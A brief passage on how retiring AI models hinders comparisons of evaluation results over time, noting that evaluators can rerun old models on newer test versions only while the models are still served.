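Retiring models also disrupts comparisons over time. Evaluators can rerun an old model on a new version of a test, as Epoch AI did for SWE-bench Verified. This is possible only while someone still serves the model, so they should do so before the vendor's retirement date.
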